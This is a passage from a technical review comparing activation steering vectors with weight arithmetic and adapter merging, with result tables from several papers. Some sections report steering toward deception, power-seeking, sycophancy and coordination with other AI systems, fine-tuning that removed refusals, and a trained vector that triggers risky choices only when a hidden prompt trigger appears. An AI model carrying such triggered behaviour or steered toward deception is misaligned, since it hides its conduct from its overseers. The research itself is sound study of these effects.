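Adding steering vectors can also strengthen their effects. *Policy Gradient Steering* reports an experiment with a network that imitates chess players of a given strength. For each of three tactics (forks, pins and skewers), the researchers computed a vector from 40 puzzles, using gradients of the network's choice of move. Each vector alone raised the log-probability of the correct move by an average of 0.40 on puzzles for its own tactic. Adding all three vectors at full strength raised the average gain to 0.80. In every combination, each tactic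 gained at least 1.5 times as much as with its own vector alone. LoRA updates for the same tactics also reinforced one another.

The three tactics probably have much in common, such as a preference for forcing moves, so each vector may supply part of what the others lack. Each vector may also have been too weak on its own. The researchers set its strength by a fixed limit on how much it could change the network's choices, and the sum of all three changed them more than a single vector did. Scaling up a single vector until it had as large an effect as the sum would distinguish between the two explanations. Both could also apply to the physics adapter that improved when merged with chemistry and biology adapters.

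### Rotation in a shared subspace

Ghasemi and colleagues tested ORBIT, their alternative to adding steering vectors, on three language models. For each trait, ORBIT takes the usual steering vector and a second direction that captures how the examples vary around it. A singular value decomposition combines the directions for all traits into one set of orthogonal axes. For each token, ORBIT rotates the part of the activation that lies in the subspace spanned by these axes towards a target direction, keeping its length the same and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

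A gate decides how much each trait contributes to the target. If s is the activation's extent along the trait's direction, the gate is

g = max(0, −s)

so the trait contributes only when the activation points away from it. The target direction is the sum of the trait directions, each multiplied by its gate. An optional extra step adds a small push towards the traits after the rotation.

The benchmarks covered five tones, such as concise and expert, and five personality traits, such as humour, empathy and deception. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores over all combinations of one, two or three traits. For plain addition, they set each combination's coefficient as high as possible while keeping the text coherent.

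| Benchmark | Traits at once | No steering | Summed vectors | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tones | 1 | 3.80 | 5.75 | 6.11 |
| Tones | 2 | 5.06 | 5.72 | 5.94 |
| Tones | 3 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.79 |
| Personality | 1 | 1.43 | 2.69 | 3.99 |
| Personality | 2 | 1.76 | 2.50 | 4.03 |
| Personality | 3 | 1.92 | 2.33 | 3.75 |

*Average scores for Llama-3.2-3B, from Ghasemi and colleagues.*

The gain from addition shrinks from 1.95 points with one tone to 0.27 with three, but this is not clear evidence of severe interference, because the scores without steering also rise, from 3.80 to 5.22. No vectors are combined in that condition, and every tone appears equally often in each row, so the judge apparently scores differently when it rates several traits at once. Comparisons between methods in the same row are therefore safer than comparisons between rows.

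ORBIT beats addition in every row of the table, including those with a single trait, where no other vector can interfere. Its lead for personality traits is 1.30 points with one trait and 1.42 with three, so most of the advantage seems to come from stronger steering in general. In the other two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the lead for personality traits roughly doubles from one trait to three, which is better evidence that ORBIT handles combinations well. But with three tones, addition scores slightly higher than ORBIT in both models. The tones include concise and expert, whose vectors have a negative cosine similarity that Ghasemi and colleagues use to illustrate cancellation.

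They also report a measure that is positive only when all the targeted traits improve. For three tones, it was slightly negative for addition in all three models and positive for ORBIT, though only 0.02 in Llama-3.2-3B. Considerable interference may remain even with ORBIT. When it steered two personality traits at once in Llama-3.2-3B, only 57% of the targeted traits improved.

ORBIT describes the subspace with orthogonal axes, but the trait directions keep their original angles within it. If two traits have a cosine of −0.45 and equal gates, the target has a cosine of 0.52 with each, the same as a plain sum of two vectors of equal length. The closest merging method is therefore KnOTS, which also preserves the angles, rather than TSV-Merge.

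The improvement must therefore come from other parts of ORBIT. The gates are a plausible source, since they restore some of the input dependence that a weight change has and a fixed steering vector lacks. If one token needs more formality and the next needs more brevity, the gates apply only the relevant vector to each. The rotation also keeps the activation's length constant, so ORBIT can act at every layer. Ghasemi and colleagues consider acting at every layer the main reason ORBIT succeeds with traits that resist steering. On six short capability tests, accuracy mostly stayed within 3 percentage points of the unsteered model.

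### Setting a value instead of adding a vector

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, changed two things about plain addition. The first change is to set the activation's position along a steering vector instead of pushing it by a fixed amount. If u is the steering vector scaled to length 1 and t is a target, such as the average activation of examples that show the trait, the new activation is

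x′ = x + (u · (t − x))u

An activation already at the target doesn't move. But when two vectors overlap, setting the second trait partly undoes the setting of the first.

The second change is meant to solve this problem. The method writes the part of the activation that lies in the span of the steering vectors as

z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + …

and sets the numbers z₁, z₂ and so on to their targets. Ogasawara and colleagues call this orthogonalising, because each trait now has its own coordinate. They prove that the order in which the user sets the traits no longer matters.

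The new coordinates make no difference to plain addition. Adding α to z₁ gives x + αu₁, which is ordinary steering. The vectors also overlap as much as before, so if their cosine is 0.87, raising z₂ by one unit still moves the activation 0.87 units along u₁. As with KnOTS, changing coordinates matters only when combined with another step, which here is setting the coordinates to chosen values.

The main experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat and multiple-choice questions about five traits, including seeking power, seeking wealth and coordinating with other AI systems. To measure interference, the researchers varied the strength of a second trait and calculated the standard deviation of the first trait's score. A lower standard deviation means less interference.

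| Measured trait and second trait | Cosine | Addition | Setting, measured trait first | Setting, measured trait second | Setting in new coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, coordination | 0.87 | 2.17 | 1.49 | 0.14 | 1.11 |
| Average of ten overlapping pairs | 0.76 | 1.51 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Wealth, myopia | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Myopia, wealth | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

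*From Ogasawara and colleagues. Each trait in an overlapping pair serves once as the measured trait, so the ten comparisons cover five pairs.*

Compared with addition, the full method reduced the disturbance by 45% for the overlapping pairs, but by 61% and 68% for wealth and myopia, whose vectors are already almost orthogonal. Separating overlapping directions can't explain why the improvement is largest where there is almost no overlap. A smaller step is a more likely cause. In the basic formulas, raising a trait's strength by one unit moves the activation by the full length of the steering vector under addition, but by half that length when the method sets the value. The exact ratio may differ in the experiments because the researchers adjusted the range of strengths for each vector.

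The new coordinates remove the dependence on order, but a trait set second, which was almost undisturbed before, is now disturbed as much as one set first. The average of the two orders is 0.67 without the new coordinates and 0.83 with them.

The method does better on a second measure, which is how far the first trait's score moves as its strength goes from −1 to 1 while the second trait stays fixed. For overlapping pairs with the second trait at 1, the average range was 1.79 with addition, 3.04 with setting and 3.51 with setting in the new coordinates. With the second trait at −1, the ranges were 1.55, 3.22 and 3.22. Most of the improvement again comes from setting the value. Adding two overlapping vectors can push an activation too far, and setting limits this. Similarly, in merging, flattening the strengths of a summed weight change limits directions that several tasks share.

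The researchers also steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards truthful, non-toxic and unbiased answers.

| Method | Bias test | Toxicity test | Truthfulness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.5% | 89.0% | 63.0% |
| Addition | 48.0% | 47.0% | 43.5% |
| Addition with adjusted range | 59.0% | 81.0% | 54.0% |
| Setting | 72.0% | 96.0% | 84.0% |
| Setting in new coordinates | 69.5% | 95.0% | 78.5% |

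*Share of questions on which the model preferred the desired answer, from Ogasawara and colleagues.*

Adjusting the range alone recovered 10 to 34 points. Much of the damage from plain addition therefore came from a badly chosen step size, as in several comparisons of merging methods. The new coordinates lowered all three scores slightly.

Some steering methods give each trait its own orthogonal directions. *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigns each trait a separate subspace and adds one for what the traits share, much like the merging methods that treat common and unique directions separately. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, this method scored 56.3 on a truthfulness test and 64.5% on a bias test, compared with 53.2 and 64.1% for an earlier method with separate, equal-sized subspaces and no shared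 one. Both methods train the intervention on examples, but the newer one also learns how much weight to give each direction, so the small improvement can't be credited to the shared subspace alone.

### Subtracting a steering vector

In contrastive activation addition, the standard method of adding a difference of averages, a positive coefficient strengthens a trait and a negative one weakens it. Subtraction has a clearer meaning here than in merging, because subtracting a steering vector from an activation that shows the trait moves the activation towards a region the model already uses, whereas subtracting a task vector moves the model to weights that no training run has produced.

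The effect is still limited in both directions. Ogasawara and colleagues varied the coefficient for a power-seeking vector and found that the score stopped falling at about −0.6. With positive coefficients, it peaked at about 0.5 and then declined. The usual coefficients of −1 and 1 both lie outside this range, so the researchers look for the range in which each vector works and choose its positive and negative limits separately.

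In a simpler setting, adding and subtracting a steering vector were about equally effective. *Policy Gradient Steering* used a small network that moves through a grid and can reach its goal by an upper or a lower route. Adding the vector raised the probability of the upper route from 43% to 82%, and subtracting it raised the probability of the lower route from 57% to 83%. The researchers also checked whether the network still took a short path, but their main results report path length only for adding the vector, which raised the average from 4.36 to 4.54 steps.

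Ogasawara and colleagues measured a side effect of subtraction. They steered a model away from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and also recorded its warmth.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Sycophancy subtracted | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Warmth added | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, by plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, by setting in new coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

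Subtracting the sycophancy vector reduced warmth almost as much as it reduced sycophancy, but adding the warmth vector barely changed sycophancy. Cosine similarity can't explain this difference, because it is the same whichever vector comes first. The difference may be because sycophancy was already high and the warmth vector had only a weak effect even on warmth.

The two effects on warmth were almost exactly additive. Adding the separate changes of −35 and +4.5 to the unsteered score gives 31, and the measured score was 30. The vectors therefore interfered little with each other, and nearly all the lost warmth came from the subtraction itself. Repairs that act only on the interaction between vectors would have had almost nothing to correct. Setting the values in the new coordinates gave a warmth score 13 points higher than plain addition did, but still 18.5 points below the unsteered model's.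 Ogasawara and colleagues suspect that the training examples are partly responsible, because few are warm without also being sycophantic.

ORBIT can also raise one trait while suppressing another by reversing a trait's direction before the rotation. Ghasemi and colleagues describe their test of this as limited.

These experiments mostly test whether the text stays coherent or whether one related trait changes. Ilharco and colleagues used a stricter test for subtraction in weight space, requiring the model to also keep its performance on an unrelated task. Staniszewski and colleagues come closer to that standard. They steer music with positive and negative coefficients, measure each piece's distance from the unsteered version, and compare methods at equal distances. However, this distance includes the intended change. A faster tempo alters the whole recording, so a large distance does not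 necessarily mean that the steering damaged anything else.

Siu and colleagues directly tested how unrelated abilities change when a direction is removed from the activations, rather than when a negative vector is added. In three of their four models, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than 2 points. The fourth, Phi-4-Mini, lost 22 points on MMLU and 28 on school mathematics problems. As with the skills subtracted from the robot-control model, a test on one or two cases could have missed the damage.

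## Experiments that compare weight arithmetic with steering

The experiments on steering vectors do not show whether the same behaviours would have combined better as changes to the weights. *First-Order Steering* comes closest to answering this, because it trained adapters for three behaviours and combined them as weights and also as steering vectors.

### Three writing styles

The behaviours are styles that can appear in any combination: overcomplicated analogies, bullet points, and pompous, archaic language. GPT-5.5 wrote about 10,000 example conversations in each style. The researchers used these to train rank-8 LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-4-E2B.

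Each steering vector is the average rate at which the activation at a chosen layer changes as an adapter's coefficient rises from zero. The adapter therefore determines both the vector's length and its direction, and adding the vector once is meant to approximate using the adapter at full strength.

A second version starts from HeRD-Merging, which adds a correction for each combination of behaviours. The researchers train the corrections by gradient descent until the merged model's next-token probabilities match those predicted by summing the adapters' separate effects on the log-probabilities. Zhu and colleagues used the same sum to detect interactions, so this in effect trains the merged model to be additive. The researchers then tune the strength of each correction to reduce the two errors of first-order steering, which come from nonlinearity and from averaging over prompts.

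They tested each method on every on/off combination of the three styles, generating 100 outputs per combination, or 800 per method. For each style, they trained a classifier that was at least 99.85% accurate on held-out examples. All the methods steered at a single layer.

| Steering method | Average | Archaic language | Bullet points | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, HeRD-Merging | 46.4 | 53.6 | 65.9 | 19.8 |
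| First-order, task arithmetic | 42.6 | 44.2 | 63.5 | 20.2 |
| Linear-AcT | 30.3 | 44.1 | 45.8 | 1.1 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 27.4 | 37.3 | 42.9 | 2.1 |
| RepE | 24.1 | 26.9 | 42.9 | 2.6 |
| ODESteer | 23.2 | 31.5 | 37.8 | 0.2 |
| RE-Control | 12.9 | 5.7 | 32.6 | 0.4 |

*Percentage of outputs that show a style when it is switched on, averaged over three models, from* First-Order Steering*.*

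Linear-AcT, ODESteer and RE-Control use the current activation to compute what to add, so they have something like the gates of a weight change. First-order steering adds a fixed vector and scored higher than they did, so gates can't explain its lead.

Most of that lead comes from Qwen, where first-order steering with HeRD-Merging averaged 64.7%, compared with 25.4% for the best other method. On Mistral the figures were 42.5% and 39.2%, and on Gemma they were effectively tied at 32.0% and 31.3%.

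The competing methods may also have been run at the wrong strength for these models, because the researchers used the settings recommended in each method's original paper. In their sample outputs, contrastive activation addition leaves Qwen's answers looking ordinary, but makes Mistral produce made-up words and Gemma repeat "imagine" over and over. The recommended strength was apparently too low for Qwen and too high for the other two. First-order vectors partly avoid this problem because they take their length from a trained adapter. Tuning each method's coefficient on each model would show how much of the 16-point lead over Linear-AcT remains.

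The scores don't measure whether the text makes sense. ODESteer had the highest bullet-point score on Mistral, 70.8%, but its sample output for that test is a string of stray characters. Some of the bullet-point scores also have little to do with steering. About 30% of Qwen's outputs counted as bulleted under RepE and RE-Control, but this is probably close to the model's normal rate, since both methods hardly changed its language or its use of analogies.

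### Scores for combinations

*First-Order Steering* averages each style's score over four settings: the style alone, with each of the other two, and with both. It doesn't report separate scores for single styles and combinations, so a method that suffers from interference can get the same score as one that doesn't. For example, a method that produced a style every time on its own but never in a combination would suffer from interference and score 25%. A method that produced the style a quarter of the time in every setting would also score 25%, but without interference.

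The difference between the two first-order versions is more informative. The corrections vanish when only one style is switched on, so both versions should then add the same vector. They should also produce the same text, because the researchers always chose the model's most probable next token. The 3.8-point gain from HeRD-Merging must therefore come from the three combined settings, where it averages about 5 points. For archaic language on Qwen, the same calculation gives a gain of about 29 points.

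This is good evidence that summed steering vectors lost some of their effect in combination on Qwen, and that an extra vector for each combination can recover part of the loss. TIES and DARE have no equivalent of this extra vector. It has to be trained on the adapters together, whereas trimming, sign election and random dropping need only the finished vectors. It also helped little on Mistral and Gemma, where the average gains were 1.8 and 0.2 points.

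### Merging the same styles as weights

The researchers also merged the adapters as weights, this time with adapters in every layer, and scored the merged models in the same way.

| Merging method | Average | Archaic language | Bullet points | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeRD-Merging | 79.9 | 70.6 | 94.4 | 74.8 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 78.5 | 68.7 | 93.3 | 73.5 |
| Task arithmetic | 78.2 | 66.1 | 94.3 | 74.2 |
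| DARE-TIES | 77.8 | 69.1 | 94.3 | 70.0 |
| KnOTS-TIES | 64.6 | 52.2 | 90.5 | 51.2 |
| TIES | 60.9 | 55.1 | 76.1 | 51.4 |

*Percentages averaged over the three models, from* First-Order Steering*.*

Plain addition at full strength scored 17 points higher than TIES. The researchers ran TIES at its default settings, which keep only the largest 20% of entries, so its lower score may be due to the usual confound of a smaller update. Trimming weakens an adapter even when only one style is switched on and there is no conflict to resolve. Tuning the coefficient could have helped TIES considerably.

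DARE raised the TIES score by 17 points, probably by disabling most of what TIES does rather than through any benefit of random dropping itself. DARE set 90% of each adapter's entries to zero. If TIES then keeps the largest 20%, it keeps every surviving entry, so trimming removes nothing. With two adapters, only about 10% of the surviving entries share a coordinate with a survivor from the other adapter, and with three adapters about 19% do. TIES simply adds the rest. DARE-TIES is therefore close to DARE with task arithmetic, and the two scored within a point of each other. Yu and colleagues saw a similar recovery when they merged an instruction model with a code model.

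KnOTS, which gives the adapters shared axes before TIES merges them, improved the average by 3.7 points, much as it did on image models. All of the gain came from the bullet-point score, and the scores for analogies and archaic language fell slightly.

The results also depend on the model. DARE-TIES was the best method on Gemma, at 71.9%, ahead of task arithmetic and HeRD-Merging at 68.5% each. TIES without DARE had the highest score for archaic language on Gemma, at 56.8%. But TIES did not have a higher average than plain addition on any model.

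### Steering at every layer

The merged models scored much higher than the steered ones, but the main comparison is unequal because steering changed one layer while merging changed all of them. *First-Order Steering* reduces this inequality in an appendix by computing steering vectors from the adapters used for merging and applying them at all layers.

| Model | Vectors at one layer | Vectors at all layers | Merged weights |
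|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55.4 | 76.4 | 89.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.7 | 32.6 | 76.7 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 31.8 | 33.7 | 68.5 |
| Average | 42.6 | 47.6 | 78.2 |

*Average percentages for first-order steering and merging, both with task arithmetic, from* First-Order Steering*.*

The last two columns use the same adapters, training examples and layers, so the remaining gap of about 31 points must come from replacing each adapter with a fixed vector. This replacement introduces both errors of first-order steering. Computing a new vector for each input would remove only the averaging error, which would show how much each error contributes.

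Steering at all layers helped Qwen, which then used analogies in 69.8% of outputs, so fixed vectors can produce even this elaborate style. The same method harmed Mistral, where the share of outputs with analogies fell from 17.1% to 0.3%. Merging the same adapters as weights produced analogies in 77.5% of Mistral's outputs, so the adapters had learned the style. Adding a vector at every layer may push the activations too far. The experiment tested only full strength, and a smaller coefficient would show whether overshooting was the problem.

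The researchers also measured how widely the vectors' squared length is spread across the layers. The spread was equivalent to an even distribution over about 7 layers in Qwen, 11 in Mistral and 20 in Gemma. A single layer should therefore capture the least of the effect in Gemma, which did have the lowest single-layer score. But adding the vectors at all layers raised that score by only about 2 points, so the spread explains at most part of Gemma's low score.

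### Subtracting two opposed fine-tunes

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* compares the two approaches on single traits such as sycophancy. Its researchers asked a model simple questions, once with an instruction to show a trait and once with an instruction to show its opposite. They removed the instructions and trained two LoRA versions of the model, one on each set of answers. The difference between the two sets of weights is the steering direction:

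w = θ₊ − θ₋ = τ₊ − τ₋

They add a multiple of w to the weights of the original model or of another model fine-tuned from it. This is task arithmetic with one addition and one subtraction. It also resembles the usual way of computing a steering vector, because anything both fine-tuned models learn, such as the form of the answers, tends to cancel.

The researchers compared this method with persona vectors, which are steering vectors computed from differences of average activations. Persona vectors were surprisingly weak on sycophancy tests that differed more from the training questions than those in earlier studies. Changing the weights worked better, especially at changing what the model answered and not just its tone. Weight steering towards "evil" answers also generalized better to multiple-choice ethics questions when the model answered directly. When the model reasoned first, activation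 steering produced final answers that contradicted the reasoning more often than weight steering did.

Two of the tests add w to a model that has already undergone other training, so they come close to testing a combination of two task vectors. In one, the researchers fine-tuned a model on mathematics problems in which the user always proposed the right answer, then tested it on problems in which the user always proposed a wrong one. Weight arithmetic reduced the resulting sycophancy more than activation steering did. In the other, fine-tuning on harmless school mathematics problems taught the model never to refuse. Adding a weight direction for refusal made it refuse harmful requests phrased as school mathematics, while activation steering based on the same data did not. Mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data also worked surprisingly well.

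These results favour weight steering for generalisation, but the researchers note that they tested side effects only with narrow multiple-choice questions. A broader test could reveal damage like that in the robot-control model. The researchers describe their results as a lower bound on what weight steering can achieve, since they made little effort to optimise it. However, a better activation method could still reduce or eliminate its advantage over activation steering.

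Persona vectors may well be a weak baseline. On the Persona Vectors dataset, *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares difference-of-means vectors with other constant vectors at the same level of coherence. In Llama-3.2-3B, the difference-of-means vectors scored 46.1 for trait expression, while the others scored 64.8 to 79.3. In Llama-3.1-8B, they scored 49.8, compared with 87.7 to 89.0 for the others. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, they scored higher than the others, at 74.8 compared with 69.5 to 73.5, so the weakness depends on the model. A commenter on the weight-arithmetic post describes an informal replication in which weight steering beat a carefully written prompt and five other methods, but lost to eight methods that change activations.

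The paper's appendix has two comparisons that bear on the cause of the difference. The first steers activations at every layer to test whether persona vectors did badly because they changed too few layers. The second trains and subtracts only the biases, which keeps the training used in weight steering but removes its dependence on the input.

The post also offers some evidence that directions in weight space keep their meaning between training runs. Cosine similarity with the "evil" direction identified most of the models fine-tuned on data known to cause broad misbehaviour. This was a test of detection, so it does not show that two such directions can be added without interference.

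### Trained vectors and adapters

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* compares changes to activations with ordinary fine-tuning on six benchmarks of reading, reasoning and mathematics. Most of the activation changes come from small trained networks, but some come from fixed vectors, one for each layer. The researchers trained everything on the benchmark tasks, which avoids comparing trained weights with untrained vectors.

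| Change to the model | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector in each layer | −2.6 | −4.7 | −3.4 |
| Rank-1 activation adapter | −2.8 | −1.5 | −2.4 |
| Rank-8 activation adapter | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Rank-8 LoRA | −2.2 | −1.7 | +0.8 |

*Average accuracy minus that of full fine-tuning, in percentage points, from* Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*.*

The first two rows are the closest available test of what a gate adds, since the rank-1 adapter has a gate and the fixed vector does not. The gate improved accuracy by 3.2 points on Gemma and 1.0 on Qwen, and made little difference on the smaller Llama model. On Llama-3.1-8B it reduced the shortfall from 1.7 to 0.9 points. These gains are modest, and fixed vectors came within 5 points of full fine-tuning in every model. They may have done so well because they were trained on a single task, and a vector that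 is always on does no harm when every input calls for the same skill.

The researchers conclude that their rank-8 adapters consistently outperform LoRA, but the Qwen results in the table contradict this. The adapters used about a tenth as many trainable parameters as LoRA. After instruction training, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 11.0% to 11.3% with the activation adapters, 10.5% with rank-8 LoRA and 11.5% with full fine-tuning. With standard errors of about half a point, these differences are too small to rank the methods. The adapters had a clearer advantage in reinforcement learning on school mathematics, where they reached 84.3% to 84.7%, compared with 81.5% for LoRA.

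The same paper also trains a LoRA update and an activation adapter together. Without a constraint, the two tended to change the activations in the same direction, and the second added little. The researchers therefore forced the two outputs to be orthogonal. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, this raised accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over unconstrained joint training. The constrained version scored best in three of the nine and tied for best in two.

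The constrained version did not clearly beat a larger LoRA adapter with slightly more parameters than the two parts together. It scored higher in five cases, lower in three and the same in one, but its average was about 0.4 points lower because of a 5-point loss on one benchmark. The experiment also concerns redundancy between two updates for the same task, where orthogonality leads the updates to learn different things during training. This is not evidence that orthogonality would help after training, when the vectors for two separate behaviours already exist.

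### Recovering steering vectors from adapters

Other researchers have recovered steering vectors from adapters by examining what an adapter adds to the activations. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studies fine-tuning whose effects spread beyond the training examples. For instance, a model trained to choose risky options may also describe itself as a risk-taker. The researchers attached a rank-64 adapter to a single layer of Gemma 3 12B. Although the adapter could write in 64 directions, the vectors it added to different tokens lay almost entirely along one direction.

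Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, tested how much of a rank-1 adapter's effect such a direction can reproduce. In four settings, they measured how often models correctly described the behaviour they had learned. Models with the adapters did so 100%, 85%, 66% and 56% of the time. With a vector extracted from each adapter, the rates were 100%, 76%, 64% and 53%. Vectors trained directly did slightly better than the adapters.

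A fixed vector can therefore replace some adapters almost completely, whereas *First-Order Steering* reported large losses for Mistral and Gemma. The behaviour probably matters, because answering a short question about one's attitude to risk takes one word, while a long answer built around an analogy requires different choices at every step. The extraction method may matter too, since these researchers measured the adapter's output at full strength, while first-order steering extrapolates from a coefficient near zero. Even for the simpler behaviours, Wang, Engels and colleagues found that extracted vectors gave more variable results than the adapters and generalised less well.

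They also found that a fixed vector can produce behaviour that depends on the input. They trained one to make the model choose risky options only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and added it whether or not the trigger was there. It worked almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. Later attention layers apparently responded to the vector differently when the trigger was present. The lack of a gate where the vector is added therefore limits steering less than the single-layer formulas imply.

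Both papers also give reasons for caution when judging vectors by the angles between them. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained vectors for the same task from different random seeds and found low cosine similarities between them, so a low cosine similarity doesn't necessarily mean that two vectors have different effects. Bozoukov and colleagues found cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19 for vectors from two different settings, and removing one setting's direction from the other's vector hardly changed that vector's effect. Neither group tested whether both effects survive when vectors for different behaviours are added together.

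### What each comparison holds fixed

If merging and steering give different results, the cause could be that one changes weights and the other changes activations, but it could also be the training data, the number of layers involved or the size of the change. No experiment so far controls for all of these.

| Comparison | What is the same | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| First-order vectors and contrastive activation addition | Example answers, layer | Method of finding the vector, its length |
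| Merged adapters and first-order vectors at all layers | Adapters, examples, layers | Dependence on the input, size of the resulting change |
| Weight steering and persona vectors | Source of the examples | Training, number of layers, size of the change |
| Rank-1 activation adapters and fixed vectors | Training task, layers | Dependence on the input, number of parameters |

The second comparison best isolates the effect of changing weights rather than activations, and weight arithmetic scores much higher. This doesn't establish that steering vectors interfere more, because the scores mix results for single styles and combinations of styles. If a fixed vector reproduces a single adapter poorly, the steered model will score lower in every setting, even without interference.

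The training data are the easiest factor to control. *Steer2Edit* (2026) fine-tunes its comparison models on the same dataset it uses to compute the steering vectors. The data still differ in one way, because fine-tuning uses only the examples that show the desired behaviour.

Controlling for size is harder, because a change of a given length in the weights has no fixed equivalent in the activations. *Steer2Edit* compares methods using curves that plot the gain in the target behaviour against the loss of other abilities, so the comparison does not depend on a single choice of strength. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of fine-tuning, LoRA and steering vectors, which also allows comparison at an equal loss of other abilities, but only for one intervention at a time. Plotting such curves for pairs of behaviours, with scores for each behaviour alone and for both together, would show whether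 the loss from combining behaviours differs between weight changes and steering vectors.
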